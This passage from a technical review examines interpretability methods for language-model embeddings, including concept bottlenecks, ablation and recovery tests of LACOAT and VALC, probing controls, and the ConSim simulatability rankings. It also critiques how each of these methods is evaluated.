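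Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to reduce the number of questions that a person has to read. Their method has four main steps:

1. Divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five, three times over, which gives four levels.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini texts from inside and outside a cluster, and ask for ten questions to which only the inside texts answer yes.
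3. Remove near-duplicates, keeping the questions that best separate the inside texts from the outside ones.
4. Train a small network for each question to predict the answer from an ordinary embedding of the text.

The table gives the rank correlation between each model's similarity scores and human ratings, multiplied by 100. The average covers seven similarity datasets, including STS-B. AnglE is the best of the ordinary embedding models compared, and CQG-MBQA is an earlier method with a single level of questions.

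| Model | Questions | STS-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | none | 89.1 | 85.9 |
| CQG-MBQA | 16,419 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 79.6 | 74.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 1 | 213 | 72.1 | 66.9 |

Readable features lower performance by about five points on STS-B and nearly seven on average. Level 3 seems the best compromise, since level 4 has four times as many questions and improves performance by less than one point.

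To shorten an explanation further, Oda and colleagues replace each question with the more general question one level up that it most strongly entails. This changes what the user reads but not the score. In a pair of texts about blood pressure, four shared questions became two. However, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which has a slightly different meaning. For many pairs of levels, over 67% of the questions entailed their replacements, but the same entailment model chose the replacements and judged whether they were entailed.

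The measure of reading effort counts only the questions whose answer is yes for both texts. Someone who asks why a score is not higher needs the questions on which the two texts differed, such as whether a text mentions accepted blood pressure thresholds.

The answers are also less transparent than they look, because they come from networks that take an ordinary embedding as input. The explanation therefore cannot show why a text got a yes. The similarity results were best when the threshold for a yes was a predicted probability of about 30%. At that threshold, an explanation includes some yes answers for which the network predicted that no was more likely. Oda and colleagues warn that people might disagree with such answers if the threshold is too low.

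*Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a different kind of readability with a smaller loss in performance. Its model, InterSent, can turn a sentence vector back into text, and it can compute a vector for what one sentence says beyond another. InterSent averaged 77.2 on the same seven datasets, compared with 78.9 for a model trained on the same data only to judge similarity. Turning the difference vector into text could help to explain why a score is below 5. But the difference operation is defined only when the first sentence contains everything in the second, and it does not measure how many points the difference took off the score.

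### Matching segments

An older approach describes the relation between the sentences directly. Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues (2016), in *Why do you say they are similar?*, divide each sentence into short segments, match them, and give each match a relation and a score from 0 to 5. This is their analysis of two headlines:

| First headline | Second headline | Relation of first to second | Score |
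|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | similar | 4 |
| killed | killed | equivalent | 5 |
| in bus accident | in road accident | more specific | 4 |
| in Pakistan | in NW Pakistan | more general | 4 |

Segments can also be labeled as opposite or more loosely related, or left unmatched. The table shows why the headlines are similar but not equivalent. A system trained on half of about 1,500 annotated pairs produced such analyses with moderate accuracy. Its F1 was 0.52 on headlines and 0.59 on image captions when a match counted as correct only if its relation and score were also right. Templates then turned the matches into English sentences.

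In a first user study, four native speakers rated the similarity of 48 pairs of headlines. Their ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.83 without explanations, 0.92 with the system's explanations and 0.90 with explanations based on human annotation. Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues call the improvement from 0.83 to 0.92 statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Practice might explain the higher correlations, because participants always rated the pairs without explanations first. Another possible reason is that the explanations could begin with a verdict such as "They are very similar", which gives away much of the answer.

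In the second study, four non-native speakers judged whether a teacher had graded a student's headline fairly. Their average agreement with the grade was 7.4 out of 10 without an explanation, 7.6 with the system's explanations and 8.8 with the human-based ones. Only the human-based explanations improved agreement significantly. The grades were always the reference scores, so the study cannot show whether the explanations would have helped people notice a wrong grade or persuaded them to accept it.

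These explanations describe the sentences rather than a model's calculation, because the overall score does not depend on the matches. Opitz and colleagues also discuss ColBERT, a search model whose score does depend on them. ColBERT finds each first-text word embedding's highest similarity to any word embedding in the second text and adds up these maxima, so the score is exactly the sum of the matched pairs' similarities. Opitz and colleagues caution that the matches are between contextual embeddings, so the words themselves may not match.

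### Concept bottlenecks for language models

A concept bottleneck can also produce exact contributions, and its output can be a number, as Koh and colleagues showed with their knee x-ray models. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 under the name CBE-PLM. For a restaurant review, the language model produces a vector, one layer converts it into activations for concepts such as food, service and noise, and a final linear layer computes the rating from these activations alone. A concept's contribution is its activation times its weight. In one illustration, negative service explains why the predicted rating is 4 and not 5, the kind of explanation a similarity score needs.

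A concept's contribution also depends on the reference point from which its activation is measured. Each concept can be positive, negative or unknown, and when Tan and colleagues correct a concept by hand to "unknown", they set its activation to its median in the training data. If the median for noise is 0.5 and its weight is 2, a review that never mentions noise still gets a contribution of 1 from that concept. Measuring activations from the median would remove this contribution.

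On restaurant reviews, the bottleneck lowered BERT's accuracy from 68.8% to 67.3% and RoBERTa's from 71.4% to 71.0%. On film reviews, where only 100 training texts had concept labels, it lowered BERT's accuracy by about three points. Labelling is expensive because an annotator may have to read a whole text to judge one concept. Tan and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to suggest more concepts and label more texts. Adding these labels directly made the restaurant models worse at recognizing concepts. Blending examples with human and machine labels during training avoided this.

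De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, found a much higher cost for a plain linear bottleneck and proposed a more flexible one, L-ICEM. It computes the score for a class as

ŷ = ∑ⱼ ŵⱼĉⱼ + b̂

where ĉⱼ is the predicted value of concept j. Unlike in an ordinary linear layer, a network chooses the weights ŵⱼ and the constant b̂ anew for every text. It bases them on concept embeddings, which are vectors that hold more information than the single number ĉⱼ. In the last row of the table, a language model supplies the concept values, so the method needs no human concept labels.

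| Model | Restaurant reviews | Drug reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.8% | 63.7% |
| Linear bottleneck | 71.4% | 34.6% |
| L-ICEM, human concept labels | 89.3% | 63.3% |
| L-ICEM, concepts from a language model | 88.8% | 66.5% |

L-ICEM recovers the lost accuracy, but its explanations are weaker than the formula suggests. For a review that praised the food and complained about rushed service and noise, the explanation was "+1 Good Food". The sum is exact, but it doesn't show why the network ignored the two complaints. In principle, the network could compute the prediction from the concept embeddings and then set weights that produce it, whatever the named concepts are. De Santis and colleagues report that changing concept values strongly affects L-ICEM's predictions, which is evidence that it does not bypass the concepts entirely.

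Information can leak through a plain bottleneck too, because an activation is a number with many digits. Suppose a "differing detail" concept should be 0 or 1, but the model outputs 0.90 for one kind of pair and 0.95 for another. The final layer can use that small difference, and the explanation will attribute its effect to "differing detail". Training the concepts and the output together, which Tan and colleagues found most accurate, encourages the model to encode such differences.

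Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address this by representing unnamed information separately. Their text-generating model, Steerling-8B, has an additive concept layer, and the score for each possible next word splits exactly into parts for known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. A similarity model built this way might attribute 1.9 points of a 3.2 score to named concepts and 1.3 to the rest, showing users how much remained unexplained. The concept layer has only 4% of the model's parameters, but the developers had to build a library of over 33,000 concepts, label more than a trillion tokens of text with it and train the model from scratch. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

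Nobody has reported results for any of these bottlenecks on STS-B. The concepts would have to describe relations between the two sentences, such as "the numbers differ" or "the second sentence is more specific". The segment labels of Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues would be a natural source. They took 2.8 minutes to annotate each pair, so labelling the 5,700 training pairs of STS-B would take about 270 hours. A bottleneck trained on these labels would also be a new model, so its explanations would not apply to a BERT model already in use.

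## Testing whether the model used the concepts

Researchers test the faithfulness of concept explanations either by concept ablation, which removes a concept and measures how much the prediction changes, or by a recovery test, which measures how well the concepts alone can reproduce the prediction. The two tests can give different results because a concept that the model does not use may often occur together with one that it does.

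### Removing a LACOAT concept

Yu and colleagues tested LACOAT by ablation. They represented each cluster by the average of its training embeddings. For each test input, they found the most important cluster in RoBERTa's last layer, subtracted its vector from the [CLS] vector and ran the prediction head on the result. As a control, they subtracted five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results.

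| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy after ablation | Predictions changed by ablation | Predictions changed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

The accuracies are not fully comparable, probably because the original ones come from a different test set. On toxicity, accuracy under the random control rose by almost 0.4 points to 91.9%, although only 0.13% of predictions changed. On a single set of examples, accuracy cannot rise by more than the share of predictions that changed. The shares of changed predictions do not have this problem.

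Removing a concept has by far the smallest effect on MNLI, the only sentence-pair task. Yu and colleagues suspect that the information needed for entailment is spread over several concepts, so enough remains when one is removed. Subtracting the two or three best-matching clusters would test this, but their experiment subtracts only one.

Some other explanations fit the published figures poorly. RoBERTa has fewer clusters with a dominant label on MNLI than on sentiment, but the most important embedding still lies in a cluster dominated by the predicted label 95% of the time on MNLI, compared with 99% on sentiment. LACOAT's first choice of cluster for an embedding is right more often on MNLI (78%) than on sentiment (71%). MNLI predictions are also not unusually stable, since random vectors changed four times as many of them as on sentiment.

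The high figures for sentiment and toxicity may have arisen because the ablation erased most of the [CLS] vector instead of removing one concept from it. The prediction would then change because the head had lost its only input. An embedding in a cluster equals the cluster's mean plus a deviation, so subtracting the mean leaves only the deviation. If deviations look much the same in every cluster, they contain no information about the original label, and the new prediction agrees with the old one only by chance. With two equally common labels, half of the predictions would then change, whatever the clusters had in common, and the results for both tasks are close to half.

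MNLI has three labels, so by the same reasoning, erasing the vector should change about two thirds of the predictions. Only 9% changed, so the deviations still contain the label. One possible reason is that LACOAT's clusters can mix [CLS] vectors with word embeddings, and the mean of a mixed cluster may be far from its [CLS] vectors. Comparing the length of the [CLS] vector before and after the subtraction would show how much of it remained.

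### Why a random vector is a weak control

A random vector of the same length as the concept vector controls for the size of the change but not its direction. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. Suppose the score depends on one direction, and subtracting a concept vector with a cosine of 0.5 to that direction lowers the score by 5 points. A random vector of the same length would typically change the score by about 0.4 points. Almost any vector computed from real embeddings would change it more, so beating the random control is weak evidence that the model used the concept.

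Another concept's vector would be a harder comparison. In this two-dimensional example, a sentiment model reads only the first coordinate and predicts "positive" when it is above zero:

| | Vector | Result of subtracting it from the review | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review | (4, 3) | | positive |
| Mean of its own cluster, praise for acting | (5, 2) | (−1, 1) | negative |
| Mean of another cluster, praise for the plot | (5, −2) | (−1, 5) | negative |

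Both subtractions flip the prediction because the clusters share the part of the vector that makes the head predict a positive review. The second coordinate distinguishes praise for acting from praise for the plot, but the head does not use it. An explanation that names the acting cluster would therefore pass LACOAT's test, even though the plot cluster has the same effect.

Subtracting a different cluster with the same dominant label would show whether the specific concept matters. If this changed far fewer predictions than subtracting the cluster in the explanation, the specific concept would matter. If it changed about as many, the results would be evidence only that the model represents the label. The 2026 comparison of LACOAT with K-means and a learned codebook found nearly equal effects on RoBERTa, which is consistent with the second outcome, but it did not test this directly.

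Concepts with different names can also overlap. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) proposes that changing one semantic feature also changes others, in proportion to the cosine similarity between their directions. If the direction from "soft" to "hard" is close to the one from "kind" to "cruel", moving a word's embedding toward "hard" should also move it toward "cruel". A researcher who ablates one of these directions and measures only the change in the prediction can't tell which concept mattered. Control concepts whose directions are at several angles to the target's would help distinguish their effects.

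### VALC's editing test

Wang and colleagues evaluated VALC by editing concepts to make a classifier more accurate. They took BERT without fine-tuning, kept it frozen, and trained only a classifier on its [CLS] vectors. With 100 concepts, they then edited each test document as follows:

1. Compute VALC's editing weights xₖ for the document's [CLS] vector.
2. For each concept k, subtract ω xₖμₖ from the [CLS] vector, where μₖ is the concept's centre and ω is a constant that sets the strength of the edit.
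3. Compute the classifier's loss on each edited vector, using the document's true label.
4. Keep the edit with the lowest loss.

The table gives the accuracy on three collections of texts sorted by subject.

| Edit | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 69.7% | 93.7% |
| Random concept | 51.1% | 69.8% | 93.7% |
| Best concept, ω = 1 | 54.6% | 73.6% | 95.5% |
| Best concept, tuned ω | 62.5% | 80.7% | 96.4% |
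| No edit, BERT fully fine-tuned | 64.4% | 82.5% | 97.8% |

VALC had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on the first two collections. On BBC News, it came second to CETopic, a topic model built on sentence embeddings, which reached 96.9%. That test set has only about 223 documents, so the gap between the two methods is one document.

The third step uses the correct answer to choose the edit, which makes these gains hard to interpret. Even meaningless edits would raise accuracy. Suppose each of 100 arbitrary edits has a 1% chance of correcting a misclassified document, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A correctly classified document stays correct as long as at least one edit leaves its classification unchanged. Accuracy on 20 Newsgroups would then rise from 51% to about 82%, well above VALC's result.

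The random control does not address this, since it chooses the concept without using the label. It also makes a much smaller edit, with ω xₖ fixed at 1/100. A fairer control would generate 100 random vectors with the same lengths as VALC's edits and choose the best for each document by the same rule.

The test also does not use VALC's explanation of a document, which consists of concept shares. The edit depends instead on a separate set of weights and on the true label. If VALC attributed a prediction to economics and the best edit removed farming, the result would still count in VALC's favour. Wang and colleagues modelled the test on the editing experiments of Koh and colleagues, but those edits give the model the true values of its concepts, not the class it should predict.

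Accuracy is the wrong measure of faithfulness because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should identify what led the model to that prediction, whether or not removing it yields the right answer. A better test would subtract the concept with the largest share in VALC's explanation, without using the label, and count how many predictions change.

The choice of model and data also limits the experiment. A frozen BERT's [CLS] vector is poor for classification, which leaves much room for improvement, as the gap between the first and last rows of the table shows. Because the model is frozen and the texts come from topic collections, the experiment provides no evidence on whether VALC's concepts affect the predictions of a BERT model fine-tuned for paraphrase or entailment.

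### Recovering the prediction from the concepts

Completeness measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy can be recovered from a set of concepts, and ConceptSHAP divides that score among them. A low score can show that the concepts leave out something important. If they reproduce only 60% of a paraphrase model's answers, no explanation built from those concepts can account for the other 40%.

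A high completeness is less informative, because random directions can have it too. Suppose the [CLS] vectors of a two-class model form two groups, each spread equally in all 768 dimensions, and the distance between the group means equals the typical distance of a vector from its own group's mean. A linear classifier that uses only the vectors' components along 20 random perpendicular directions can still tell the groups apart 98.7% of the time, which gives a completeness of about 0.97. The label affects the vector so strongly that almost every direction carries some information about it. A completeness score therefore needs to be compared with the score for the same number of random directions.

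The score also depends on the method used to turn the concepts back into a prediction. A new network trained for this purpose may learn to use information that the original model did not use. It is safer to rebuild the embedding from the concepts and pass it to the model's own head, though the rebuilding step may also need training.

For VALC, Wang and colleagues report a recovery score that they call faithfulness. The score is the accuracy of a logistic regression whose inputs are the concepts VALC infers for a document. It was 89.8% on 20 Newsgroups, 99.5% on M10 and 100% on BBC News, an average of 96.4%.

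It is unclear whether the regression predicted the true labels or the model's answers, and whether it was tested on new documents. An accuracy of 89.8% would be very surprising for predicting the true labels of new documents. In the same study, even a fully fine-tuned BERT found the true label of only 64.4% of 20 Newsgroups test documents, and adding the concept shares to the [CLS] vector as extra inputs raised a classifier's accuracy from 51.3% to only 51.7%. The regression probably predicted the model's answers, or was scored on the documents used to fit it.

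Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on BBC News to the dataset's small size, which they say makes a high score easier to achieve. This explanation points to the second possibility, because a small dataset is easier to fit but usually makes prediction on new documents harder.

Even if the regression predicted the model's answers on new documents, this would show only that the concepts are associated with the answers, not that the model used them. The model classifies documents by subject, and VALC's concepts are mostly subjects, so any good summary of what a document is about would let someone guess the model's answer, even a summary made without access to the model.

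Reconstruction error, another recovery measure, is the squared difference between an embedding and the version rebuilt from its concepts. Like VALC's bound, it does not depend on the prediction, so a concept space can score well by capturing large differences between embeddings that the head does not use.

### Information that the head ignores

Suppose the [CLS] vector of an entailment model has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentences share most of their words and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if either sentence contains a negation. The head predicts "entailed" when the first number is above 0.5 and gives the second number no weight. In 100 test pairs, the two properties occur together as follows:

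| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10 | 40 |
| No negation | 40 | 10 |

The tests give different results for the two concepts:

| Test | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of recovering the concept from the vector | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of guessing the prediction from the concept | 100% | 80% |
| Predictions that change when the concept's number is set to 0 | 50% | 0% |

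The vector encodes negation perfectly, and negation predicts the model's output well, but the model does not use negation. Someone who relied only on the first two tests would wrongly tell users that the model rejects an entailment because the input contains "not".

Ablation gives the right answer in this example only because each concept has its own coordinate. In a real model, researchers have to estimate a concept's direction, for instance by subtracting the average vector of inputs without the concept from the average of those with it. Pairs with a negation have an average overlap of 0.2, and the others have 0.8, so the estimated direction for negation is (−0.6, 1). Subtracting it moves each of the 40 pairs with a negation and low overlap from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0), which changes the prediction to "entailed". The ablation would thus suggest that negation matters, although it changed the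 predictions only by altering the overlap.

Matching the examples would solve the problem in this case. If the inputs with and without a negation had the same overlap on average, the estimated direction would be (0, 1), and subtracting it would change nothing. For real sentence pairs, a researcher has to know which other properties to match, such as overlap, length and topic.

### Can embeddings predict nonsense?

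Many studies infer what word embeddings encode by training a small model to predict human descriptions of words from their embeddings. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) repeated such experiments with controls. They used three datasets of word properties and BERT's embeddings from before its first transformer layer, which do not yet depend on context. In the McRae dataset, people listed features of 541 things, such as "bird" for a raven. The Buchanan dataset has similar lists for 4,436 words. The Binder dataset has ratings of about 535 words on qualities such as brightness, and the study used 62 of these qualities.

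The table shows how well a linear method predicted the properties of words outside its training data. F1 measures how well the method's ten highest-ranked features match those that people listed.

| What the method predicts | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, from those same properties | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
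| Randomly reassigned properties, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Differences in word length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The second row is an upper bound, since the input already contains the answer. For the McRae features, this bound is only 0.27, partly because 67% of them belong to a single word. A score of 0.25 from BERT is therefore close to the maximum, even though it looks poor. For the same reason, a difference in raw scores between datasets is weak evidence of which properties BERT encodes better.

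The last row replaces each Binder rating with the difference in letter count between the word and the name of the quality. These differences have nothing to do with what the words mean, yet BERT's embeddings predicted their ranking about as well as they predicted the ranking of the real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues think this happens because so many of the differences are tied.

They conclude that predicting properties accurately does not show that the embeddings encode them, and that such methods detect which words are similar. A measure of whether words keep the same nearest neighbours supported this. On the Binder data, it gave 0.56 for real ratings, 0.30 for the letter differences and 0.19 for randomly reassigned ratings.

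*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, January 2026), a post-mortem by an overlapping group, draws a broader conclusion from the same experiments. It states that reassigned features scored nearly as well as real ones, but in its own table the real features scored much better, with 0.25 against 0.10 for McRae and 0.18 against 0.06 for Buchanan.

The 0.10 could also come from guessing the most common features every time, even if random features can't be learned. No method can predict truly random features of new words better than this. The reassignment probably left some features more common than others, which would make such guesses right more often. Any recovery test should include this baseline. If 80% of a model's answers are "not a paraphrase", a method that always guesses this answer matches the model 80% of the time without using any concepts.

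Another control replaced the categories of each McRae word with random ones, so a raven might be labeled a fruit. F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is not strong evidence that the method is insensitive to meaning, because most features stayed correct. Words in this dataset have 13 features on average, and only three of the raven's features are categories.

In their post-mortem, Abdelhalim and colleagues also found that by the middle layers, the vector at a word's position no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the word's original embedding. The vector may still represent the word, because a layer can rotate a vector without losing its information. Attention diagrams still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the words' embeddings or added noise, which is a good reason to distrust attention patterns that merely look right. This concern applies to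 VALC, which uses attention to weight each word.

None of these experiments involved a fine-tuned model or a prediction about two sentences, but their controls are easy to adapt. To check whether a classifier has found the concept "the second sentence adds a detail" in a set of [CLS] vectors, one can retrain it with the concept's labels shuffled among the sentence pairs, much as Rozanova and colleagues did with random labels.

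A model with random weights is a useful control for testing whether training produced a concept, rather than whether the model used it. An untrained BERT still gives different words different vectors, so a method might find clusters of political words in it even though the model has learned nothing about politics. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this risk is real by running such a control on an untrained GPT-2. If VALC or LACOAT found equally readable concepts in an untrained BERT, the readability of the concepts would not be evidence of what fine-tuning had taught the model.

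### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness and readability, but these may not measure what their names suggest. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 of them with methods that psychologists use to evaluate questionnaires.

They define a concept by an activation function a(h), which turns an internal vector h into a number that is positive when the concept is active. For a concept activation vector, a(h) = vᵀh + b, where v is the concept's direction and b is a constant. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), negative values become zero. The faithfulness of a concept is the average change in the model's output when one perturbs h. They used two kinds of perturbation:

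- A gradient measure moves h by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the activation most.
- An ablation measure makes the smallest change to h that brings the activation to zero.

If a(h) = vᵀh, the ablated vector is

h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v

For example, let h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1). Then vᵀh = 4 and vᵀv = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), whose activation is 0. If the concept instead comes from an SAE with b = −2, its activation at h is 2, and subtracting v only once, which gives (2, 0), reduces it to 0. By contrast, LACOAT's ablation subtracts a cluster's whole average vector, regardless of how strongly the input expresses the concept.

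The change in output can be the change in the model's loss, in its score for the predicted answer or in its score for the true answer. It can also be the divergence between the output probabilities before and after. Li and colleagues omitted the gradient version of the divergence measure because it was too slow to compute, which left seven faithfulness measures.

The seven readability measures are based on either the words that activate a concept or the words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce. Six measure how similar these words are to one another, using their embeddings or how often they occur together. In the seventh, GPT-4 describes the concept and then tries to predict its activations from the description.

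Li and colleagues first tested whether each measure was reliable, meaning that it gave consistent results. They computed each measure twice on the same concepts and compared its results across ten batches of text, requiring a consistency of at least 0.9 in both tests. Four measures fell below this minimum. The GPT-4 score varied too much when repeated, and the loss-based gradient measure and the two measures based on words occurring together varied too much between batches.

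They then tested validity, or whether each measure captures what it should. They compared the readability measures with ratings from three people, who agreed with one another fairly well. The table gives the rank correlations between these ratings and three of the automatic measures.

| Automatic measure | Readability of activating words | Readability of produced words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 score | 0.67 | 0.12 |
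| Embedding similarity of activating words | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Embedding similarity of produced words | 0.23 | 0.80 |

Embedding similarity did as well as GPT-4, which cost about a dollar per concept. But embedding similarity inherently favours concepts whose words have similar meanings. A concept such as "the two numbers differ" could be clear to a reader and still activate on unrelated words.

No such standard exists for faithfulness, since nobody knows which concepts the model actually used. The best available check was whether the faithfulness measures agreed with one another. Their Kendall correlations averaged about 0.5. At that level, two measures order a pair of concepts the same way about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Measures that shared a perturbation or a way of comparing outputs agreed more than the others, so some of the agreement probably comes from the shared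 calculation. A study that reports only one measure could well have ranked its concepts differently with another.

The correlations between faithfulness and readability measures ranged from 0 to 0.3. The more readable of two concepts is therefore only slightly more likely, if at all, to have the larger effect on the output. This is direct evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are distinct, and a reason not to choose concepts by how clear they look.

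Li and colleagues also used their measures to compare methods. SAE features did better than single neurons on every measure shown, and a concept activation vector did better than both. But the scores for SAE features and neurons are averages over 100 randomly chosen concepts each, while the score for the concept activation vector comes from a single concept, harmful questions, for which they had labelled examples, so it is weak evidence about how concept activation vectors perform in general.

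The main experiments used a middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small model that predicts the next word, and the results were similar in other layers and in GPT-2. Next-word prediction has tens of thousands of possible outputs, while a paraphrase model has two and a similarity model produces a single score, so agreement between the measures could be higher or lower for these models. Computing several measures on the same fine-tuned model would show how closely they agree. This would take little compute, because each ablation at the [CLS] vector requires only one more pass through the prediction head.

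## Comparison with word scores, topic models and written reasons

LACOAT explains a prediction with a cluster of training examples, SHAP with a score for each word, a topic model with a topic, and a text generator with a sentence. These explanations are hard to compare because researchers usually test each kind differently. They test word scores by masking words in the input and rerunning the model, and concepts by subtracting a vector from the model's internal activations. Suppose masking the five highest-scoring words changed 30% of a sentiment model's predictions. That figure could not be compared with the 44% that Yu and colleagues changed by subtracting a LACOAT cluster, because there is no basis for treating five words as equivalent to one cluster.

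The result of a comparison also depends on what the explanations are for. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as deciding when to trust a prediction. Tests of utility can include every kind of explanation, since a reader can try to use any of them, but an explanation can be useful without describing what the model did.

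Only one of the published comparisons below was built around sentence-pair tasks, and it did not include a concept method.

### VALC against word scores and topic models

Wang and colleagues compared VALC with SHAP, LIME and two topic models, BERTopic and CETopic, in their editing test, which changes a [CLS] vector to make a classifier more accurate. VALC ranked first on two of the three text collections and second, behind CETopic, on the third.

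SHAP and LIME normally score words, but the editing test changes the [CLS] vector, so Wang and colleagues applied both methods to single dimensions of that vector. This puts SHAP and LIME at a disadvantage. Suppose a wrong label leads the right one by 3 points, and all 768 dimensions contribute equally to the lead. Each contributes about 0.004 points, so removing one doesn't change the prediction. Subtracting a VALC concept can change all 768 dimensions at once, because the concept has a value in each of them.

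A fairer test would let SHAP and LIME edit enough dimensions to match the length of VALC's edit. Another would use the methods as intended, by deleting high-scoring words from the text and rerunning BERT. The current comparison shows that single dimensions are poor units for editing, but it provides no evidence about word scores.

BERTopic and CETopic needed less adaptation because they already work with embeddings. Both cluster the embeddings of whole documents and describe each cluster by its characteristic words. They were designed to summarize a collection of texts, so they don't determine how much each word in a document contributed to a classifier's prediction. The editing test doesn't require word contributions, and its three datasets are sorted by subject, which suits topic models. CETopic's narrow win on BBC News suggests that a method can do well on the test by grouping documents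 well by subject, even if it doesn't explain the classifier.

Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison on sentence pairs, where a topic model would have the same difficulty as VALC.

### Human ratings of LACOAT

Yu and colleagues asked people to compare LACOAT with integrated gradients, which score words, and with COCKATIEL, which finds concepts by matrix factorisation. Four raters scored the usefulness of each of the three explanations from 1 to 3, with ties allowed. Every rater judged every test input, giving 400 annotations in total.

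The four raters scored LACOAT at least as high as both alternatives on 85%, 72%, 77% and 87% of the inputs. When Yu and colleagues averaged the raters' scores, the figure was 89%.

Counting ties in LACOAT's favour makes the individual percentages hard to interpret. A rater who scored all three explanations equally on 80 of 100 inputs, preferred COCKATIEL on 15 and preferred LACOAT on 5 would produce 85% for LACOAT and 95% for COCKATIEL. Even random scores would put LACOAT level or ahead 52% of the time. Exact ties should be rarer after averaging, so the 89% is better evidence. The corresponding percentages for the other two methods would show how large LACOAT's lead was.

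Agreement among the raters was only fair, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This figure probably overstates their agreement, because each rater's ranking was compared with an average that included it.

The ratings measure perceived usefulness, not faithfulness. Raters could not observe which features RoBERTa or BERT had used, and a cluster of similar film reviews may be more informative to read than a few highlighted words. Yu and colleagues print examples of the explanations that raters judged, and these come from part-of-speech tagging and film reviews. Readers of a cluster of entailment pairs would have to work out what relation the pairs share, so the preference for LACOAT might not extend to entailment.

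### ConSim's simulated readers

Simulatability replaces opinions with a task. It measures how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Human studies of this kind are expensive, so in *ConSim* (2025) Poché and colleagues used a language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, as the reader. The full procedure has three steps:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
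2. It reads 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, in some versions with the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts, without any explanation.

The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gives the correct label would be expected to score only 50%. To do better, it has to predict some of the classifier's mistakes.

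Accuracies from different datasets or classifiers are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues ranked the methods as in an election. They compared every pair of methods within each setting, and a method's final rank depends on how many others it beats or ties with in the overall count. The table shows ranks over all settings and for three subsets of them. "Single dimensions" treats each number in the embedding as a concept.

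| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB reviews | DistilBERT with non-negative embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Single dimensions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

NMF ranked first overall, though it was tested only on models fine-tuned to have non-negative embeddings. Sparse autoencoders and ICA followed, while PCA and SVD did worse than giving no explanation. Poché and colleagues suggest that these two do poorly because they pack information about all inputs into as few dimensions as possible, whereas NMF and sparse autoencoders activate only a few concepts for each text.

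The ranking varies between subsets. On IMDB, only NMF did better than no explanation. Single dimensions ranked first in the version of DistilBERT with non-negative embeddings. They are therefore not always poor units of explanation, although they were poorly suited to VALC's editing test. PCA also ranked above no explanation in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models.

A ranking by wins doesn't account for the size of each win, so a method that gets one more answer right than its rival in every setting ranks as high as one that gets ten more right. A more serious concern is that explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy when the prompt used the real class names, such as "surgeon" and "nurse". They helped only when the prompt replaced the names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues suspected that, when given the real names, GPT-4o-mini was classifying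 the texts itself without using the concepts.

### When the simulator solves the task itself

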